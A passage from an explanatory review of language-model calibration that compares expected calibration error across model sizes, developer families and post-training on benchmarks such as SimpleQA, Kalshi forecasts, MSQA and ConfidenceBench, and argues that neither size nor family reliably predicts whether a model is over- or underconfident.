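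Researchers also use "calibration" and "underconfidence" to describe a property of whole texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare the average unpredictability of a model's generated text, measured by the model's own probabilities, with its log loss on human text. Base models with up to 72 billion parameters generated text that was too unpredictable, which they treat as underconfidence. Making a model ten times larger reduced this error by only about a tenth on ordinary text, but by about half on computer code. The largest instruction-tuned models generated text that was too predictable. This measure doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, so a model can be underconfident by it and still be overconfident about its answers.

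### Does family matter more than size?

Four models in Wu and colleagues' study answered between 17.6% and 20.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but their ECEs differed by up to 20 points.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8 |

All four models must have been overconfident, because their ECEs are far higher than their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less overconfident than the others mainly because it stated lower confidence. Its mean confidence was at most 66.6%, while the means for the other three were probably between 80% and 89%.

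Forecasts of real events show an even larger difference. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events that happened after the models' training. All five were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395. Their accuracy was comparable, so it can't explain the difference. Equally accurate models also differed on Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles, where o3 was underconfident and two Gemini models were slightly overconfident.

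Models can therefore differ widely for reasons other than accuracy. Model family may not be the reason, because a model's position often changes with the test. GPT-5.2 did badly on the Kalshi forecasts, but Chen and colleagues called it the only reasonably calibrated model on MSQA's questions about local culture, with an ECE of 34.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest ECE of the 12 models on SimpleQA, but its ECE of 58.9 on MSQA was among the worst that Chen and colleagues report. Both tests consist of short factual questions, so the reversal is hard to attribute to a completely different kind of task. The prompts were different, however. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps in their knowledge and not to overstate what they knew, and most were still badly overconfident.

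Models from the same developer can also differ widely in calibration. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-120b got 8.9% and 12.0% of the questions right, with ECEs of 84.2 and 58.5 points. This difference in ECE is as large as most of the differences between developers. The two models come from different generations, and gpt-oss-120b works through a problem before answering, so their shared developer may be weak evidence of how either was trained.

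On ConfidenceBench, ECE varied more within one family than between the best models of three, which appears to contradict the claim about family. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had ECEs of 0.067, 0.069 and 0.086. Google's best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, had an ECE of 0.344. But Flash-Lite was also 27 points less accurate than Pro, about the same as the 26-point gap in ECE. If the two models were equally confident, and Flash-Lite was overconfident in nearly every bin, the difference in accuracy alone could have produced most of the gap in ECE. Reasoning effort made much less difference. GPT-5 had an ECE between 0.067 and 0.078 at all three settings, a range no larger than the variation between runs.

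Post-training can also change the sign, even when model size and family stay the same. The direction of its effect differs across studies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration in six open models, but in the study of 80 models, the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had lower ECE than the base versions.

The terminal tasks offer the most direct test of whether size and family determine the signed error, because Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B share both. Tmax-9B was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B by 16 points on TBLite and by 17 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its higher success rate accounts for 13 of the 16 points and 10 of the 17, and its lower predictions account for the rest. Further training changed the signed error more than a tenfold increase in size did in any of the four Llama 2 comparisons.

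The evidence suggests that models with the same accuracy can differ by 20 points or more on signed measures, and that neither size nor family reliably predicts the difference. This is a weaker claim than the usual one. A stronger test would need several sizes from several families, all answering the same questions. Tao and colleagues' study has that design, and reporting each model's mean confidence and accuracy alongside its ECE would be enough to separate the effects of size, family and accuracy on the direction of the error.
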